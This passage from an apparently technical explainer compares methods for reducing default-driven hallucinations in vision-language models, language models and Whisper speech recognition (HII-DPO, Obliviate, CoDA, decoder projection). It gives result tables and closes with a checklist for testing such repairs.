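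The researchers left real clocks showing 10:10 out of the test, so it is unclear whether the trained model still recognises that time when it is correct. The model's general ability hardly changed. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 54.3% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, and fell from 84.7% to 84.2% on TextVQA, which tests reading text in photographs.

### Pictures that trigger the error

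Rebalancing requires an engineer to know the skew in advance. HII-DPO, the method of Yang and colleagues, instead searches for pictures that make a particular model hallucinate:

1. An object detector finds objects of COCO's 80 kinds in a photograph.
2. The program covers every object of one kind, runs the detector again, and repeats until the detector finds none.
3. The model describes the masked picture ten times. The program keeps the picture if at least five descriptions name the missing object.
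4. The model writes alternative next sentences for the same unfinished description. The program pairs a sentence that names only objects the detector can find with one that names an absent object.
5. Training makes the model prefer the accurate sentence.

The shared beginning matters because a description with one false object is still mostly true, and penalising all of it would also discourage the true parts.

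Step 5 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In simplified notation:

loss = −log σ(β [*r*(accurate) − *r*(false)])

Here *r* is the logarithm of a sentence's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original model. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training responds to the difference between the two sentences' values of *r*. At the start both values are 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls when the accurate sentence's *r* rises relative to the false one's. This can happen even when both sentences become less likely, if the false one's probability falls by a larger factor, so an engineer should check for side effects.

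The researchers built the training pairs from 8,000 photographs and tested the model on other photographs. The table compares LLaVA-1.5-7B before training, after SENTINEL, an earlier sentence-level method, and after HII-DPO. The last column shows the results of adding the masked pictures to SENTINEL's data in a different way, explained below.

| Measure | Before | SENTINEL | HII-DPO | SENTINEL + masked pictures |
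|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with a hallucinated object | 52.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| Descriptions that name the masked object | 68.6% | 38.8% | 18.8% | 8.6% |
| "Yes" when asked about the masked object | 52.2% | 38.3% | 28.1% | 13.5% |
| Accuracy on general picture questions (VQAv2) | 78.5% | 78.4% | 77.8% | 77.0% |
| Accuracy on science questions with pictures | 66.8% | 69.2% | 68.6% | 67.9% |

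SENTINEL achieved almost all of the reduction on ordinary photographs without masked pictures. Masked pictures help most when the test also hides an object. A model could do well on such a test by learning that a black patch means something is missing, but that cannot explain the smaller gain on ordinary photographs.

When the program masked each object only once, 9.2% of captions still contained a hallucinated object, compared with 4.0% after repeated masking. If parts of an object remain visible, a supposedly false sentence can be partly true.

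For the last column, the researchers trained the model to assign a lower probability to a correct description of the original photograph when it was shown the masked version. This had the strongest effect on hallucinations and caused the largest drop in general accuracy. If the program hides the sink in a photograph of a kitchen, the rest of the description is still true, but training penalises all of it. Yang and colleagues report that the model becomes more cautious and writes less.

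The main results for HII-DPO do not include the share of real objects that the captions mention, so part of its improvement may also come from captions that mention fewer objects.

### Unlearning false fragments

Obliviate, the repair from *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, uses the model's mistakes on its training pictures. The model captions the pictures again, and a program compares the objects it names with the labels. Where a caption names an absent object, the program extracts the surrounding fragment, such as "and there is a laptop beside it". It ends the fragment at punctuation or at a correctly named object, so that training does not penalise true content.

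The loss has two parts:

loss = −log *P*(correct text) + α × log *P*(false fragment)

The first part is the ordinary training loss on correct captions and other training answers. The second part makes the false fragment less likely, and α sets its weight. The second part has no lower limit, because cutting the fragment's probability from 1% to 0.1% reduces the loss as much as cutting it from 10% to 1%. With too much weight on this part, training would keep suppressing fragments even if everything else got worse. In a test, the model answered correctly for 70.8% of masked pictures at an α of 0.01, 82.2% at 0.02 and 66.8% at 0.05.

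Obliviate changes only the output head, about 2% of the parameters. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B this took 10 GPU-hours, compared with 26 for training the whole model. Obliviate also raised the F1 score on POPEv2, the benchmark that hides objects in training pictures, from 81.91 to 83.38, whereas training the whole model lowered it to 80.44.

The next table shows how both kinds of answer changed on POPEv2. The "yes" figures after training are calculated from the published accuracy on masked pictures and the overall share of "yes" answers.

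| Model | Correct "no", object masked | Correct "yes", object visible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.0% → 84.2% | 95.4% → 82.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 65.8% → 70.4% | 94.4% → 91.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94.2% → 91.6% | 88.4% → 92.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 77.8% → 90.4% | 96.2% → 92.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.2% → 90.4% | 94.6% → 85.0% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B became much better at identifying when an object was absent, but it also answered "no" more often when the object was visible. The gain was larger than the loss, so the model did more than exchange one error for another. Qwen2-VL-2B, which originally leaned slightly towards "no", shifted towards "yes".

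Part of the repair therefore seems to be a general shift towards "no". An engineer could produce such a shift without unlearning, by subtracting a fixed amount from the score for "yes". Comparing the two methods at the same rate of correct "yes" answers would show how much more Obliviate achieves.

On the original POPE benchmark, LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 score rose from 77.57 to 84.50. The share of its captions with a hallucinated object also fell, from 46.7% to 34.7%. A shift towards answering "no" cannot explain that drop, because captioning involves no yes-or-no answers. Newer models improved little on captions, with the share falling from 19.7% to 19.0% for LLaVA-NeXT-13B and from 15.4% to 15.2% for Qwen2-VL-72B.

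### Removing the default from the scores

An engineer can also leave the model unchanged and correct its scores as it answers. CoDA, which Zhang and colleagues designed to counter overshadowing, compares the scores for the full prompt with those for a version with one part masked. In their example, a model asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning named Yoshua Bengio, who is not African. If masking "African" hardly changes the answer, the model is probably giving that word too little weight.

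CoDA masks candidate words in turn. For each, it checks which possible next tokens become more likely without the word, and which stay plausible only with it. From these changes it decides whether the rest of the prompt is overshadowing the word. If so, it scores the possible tokens again:

score(*y*) = log *P*(*y* | full prompt) − log *P*(*y* | masked prompt)

Suppose the default name has a probability of 40% with the full prompt and 50% with the masked one, while the right name has 20% and 2%. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 0.8 for the default name and 10 for the right one, so the correction selects the right name even though the default was more probable with the full prompt.

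The subtraction scores tokens by the relative change in their probability, regardless of how probable they are. A third name with a probability of 8% under the full prompt and 0.6% under the masked one would have a ratio of 13 and beat the right name. CoDA limits this risk by excluding tokens with less than a hundredth of the top token's probability, but the third name would pass that test. For tokens that are plausible only with the full prompt, CoDA uses a different penalty, based on the tokens that the masked prompt favours.

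The table shows the share of exactly correct answers with ordinary decoding and with CoDA.

| Task | Llama-2-7B-chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap: end a proverb with an unusual word | 28.8% → 41.9% | 31.3% → 42.5% |
| MemoTrap: translation | 47.5% → 56.2% | 49.4% → 58.6% |
| MemoTrap: science | 33.4% → 38.9% | 36.7% → 43.7% |
| NQ-Swap: follow a passage that contradicts the usual answer | 8.5% → 26.8% | 12.6% → 27.7% |
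| Overshadowing: questions about time | 41.4% → 65.0% | 39.5% → 61.2% |
| Overshadowing: synthetic facts | 20.8% → 46.8% | 21.6% → 49.5% |

CoDA beat every other method in the comparison. One of those methods, asking the model to reason step by step, slightly lowered accuracy on the questions about time. But CoDA was still wrong on nearly three quarters of the NQ-Swap questions. It also helped less when the common fact was much more frequent or the shared wording was longer, which are the same conditions that make overshadowing worse.

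All three benchmarks test cases in which a familiar answer misleads the model. The main results include no ordinary prompts, where the familiar answer is right and subtracting its score could make the output worse. How much worse would depend on how often CoDA wrongly flags a word as overshadowed. CoDA also must rerun the model for each word it masks.

### Keeping Whisper quiet

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, has a filter for recordings without speech. It discards a transcript if the model's estimated probability of "no speech" is high and its confidence in the text is low. Aparin and colleagues point out that hallucinated text often passes this filter because the confidence is high and the "no speech" probability is low. Researchers in 2026 tried several ways to change those estimates.

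Aparin and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's internal state into a much longer list of features, few of which are active at once. For Whisper small, it converts 768 numbers into 6,144 features, with 50 active at a time. A linear classifier finds the features that best predict hallucination, and the method weakens or strengthens them before Whisper writes its transcript. *AudioSAE* (2026) had earlier steered Whisper with such features and measured success by the no-speech probability.

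Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala changed the decoder, the part of Whisper that writes the text. They compared its internal states on sounds that produced text with those on sounds that it correctly left blank, and found the few directions in which the states differed most. Their method removes the part of each state that lies along those directions. The "gated" version does this only when Whisper initially estimates at least a 5% probability of "no speech" (for large-v3), so it doesn't affect most clear speech.

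*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* describes fine-tuning the model on sounds with blank transcripts and on synthetic voices saying phrases such as "thank you for watching". The synthetic voices are included so that the model still transcribes those phrases when someone says them.

The table compares the repairs on Whisper large-v3. Word error rate, measured here on clear recordings of English audiobooks, is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

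| Repair | Hallucination rate without speech | Word error rate on speech |
|---|---|---|
| Feature steering | 86.88% → 27.33% | Small increase |
| Decoder projection, always on | 47.2% → 0.85% | 4.06% → 12.95% |
| Decoder projection, gated | 47.2% → 4.09% | 4.06% → 6.17% |
| WhisperX, with a separate speech detector | 47.2% → 5.24% | 4.06% → 2.67% |
| Fine-tuning with spoken phrases | 99.9% → 47.8% | 3.5% → 4.1% |

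The hallucination rates come from different recordings, so only the three rows that start from 47.2% can be compared directly with each other. The fine-tuning test looks especially hard because most of its recordings had already made large-v3 write words over silence or noise. The fine-tuned model wrote words for one of 42 recordings of plain room noise, compared with 26 for the original model.

Of the three repairs tested on the same recordings, the separate speech detector best balances reducing hallucination with keeping clear speech. It removes non-speech before Whisper receives it, so Whisper can't respond to it with the default output. The gated projection gives a slightly lower hallucination rate but discards 2.86% of the clear speech recordings, and the always-on version discards 10.50%. Deleting known stock phrases after transcription lowers the average hallucination rate only from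 47.2% to 44.1%.

The fine-tuning study also shows that correcting the skew can make a model default to silence instead. It compared 33 pairs of models, and the two models in each pair differed only in whether their training data included the spoken phrases. Among the models trained without the phrases, the one that produced text least often did so for 7.1% of the difficult recordings. But it recovered only 29.2% of the phrases when someone actually said them, compared with 69.8% for the original Whisper, and its word error rate was 11.3%.

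Adding the spoken phrases reduced hallucination in 31 of the 33 pairs and improved the recovery of real phrases in 32. It also reduced the share of blank transcripts in the training data from 77% to 47%. The benefit may come from training on those specific phrases or from having a smaller share of blank transcripts. Adding the same number of other spoken sentences instead would help show which.

### How to check a repair

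An engineer should choose the tests before training and keep their inputs out of the training data. Each test should run on both the original and the repaired model:

1. **Test defaults that the repair did not target.** After training on evenly distributed clock times, for example, test dogs with five legs. If those errors stay the same, the repair was specific to clocks. If they also fall, the model may see better or may have become more cautious in general, and the remaining tests help to distinguish these. The alteration should differ from the one used in training, so a model trained on black rectangles should face pictures with natural-looking edits.

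2. **Test ordinary inputs for which the default is right.** These include clocks that do show 10:10, dogs with four legs and people who really say "thank you for watching". A model that has learned to avoid an answer will fail here.

3. **Look for the opposite error.** For yes-or-no questions, report wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers separately. For captions, report the length and the share of real objects mentioned. For speech, count blank transcripts of real sentences, and for factual questions count refusals. A simple comparison, such as a fixed penalty on "yes", shows whether the repair does more than shift the balance.

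4. **Test general ability widely.** One version of Whisper that *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* tested, fine-tuned on Malay, matched large-v3 on English audiobooks, with a word error rate of 3.5%. Across 58 languages, however, its median character error rate was 1.05, compared with 0.075 for large-v3. (The rate can exceed 1 because it counts added characters.) The paper's own best model also got worse across those languages, with an average rate of 0.398, up from 0.305. Training loss is no substitute for such tests, since the models trained without spoken phrases usually had a lower loss and worse transcripts.

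5. **Weigh the results by how people use the model.** On POPEv2, Obliviate made LLaVA-1.5-7B 35.2 points more accurate on absent objects and 13.4 points less accurate on visible ones. If both kinds of error matter equally, the repair lowers the total as long as fewer than about 72% of questions concern visible objects (35.2 ÷ 48.6). If a missed object is twice as costly as an invented one, the limit falls to about 57%.
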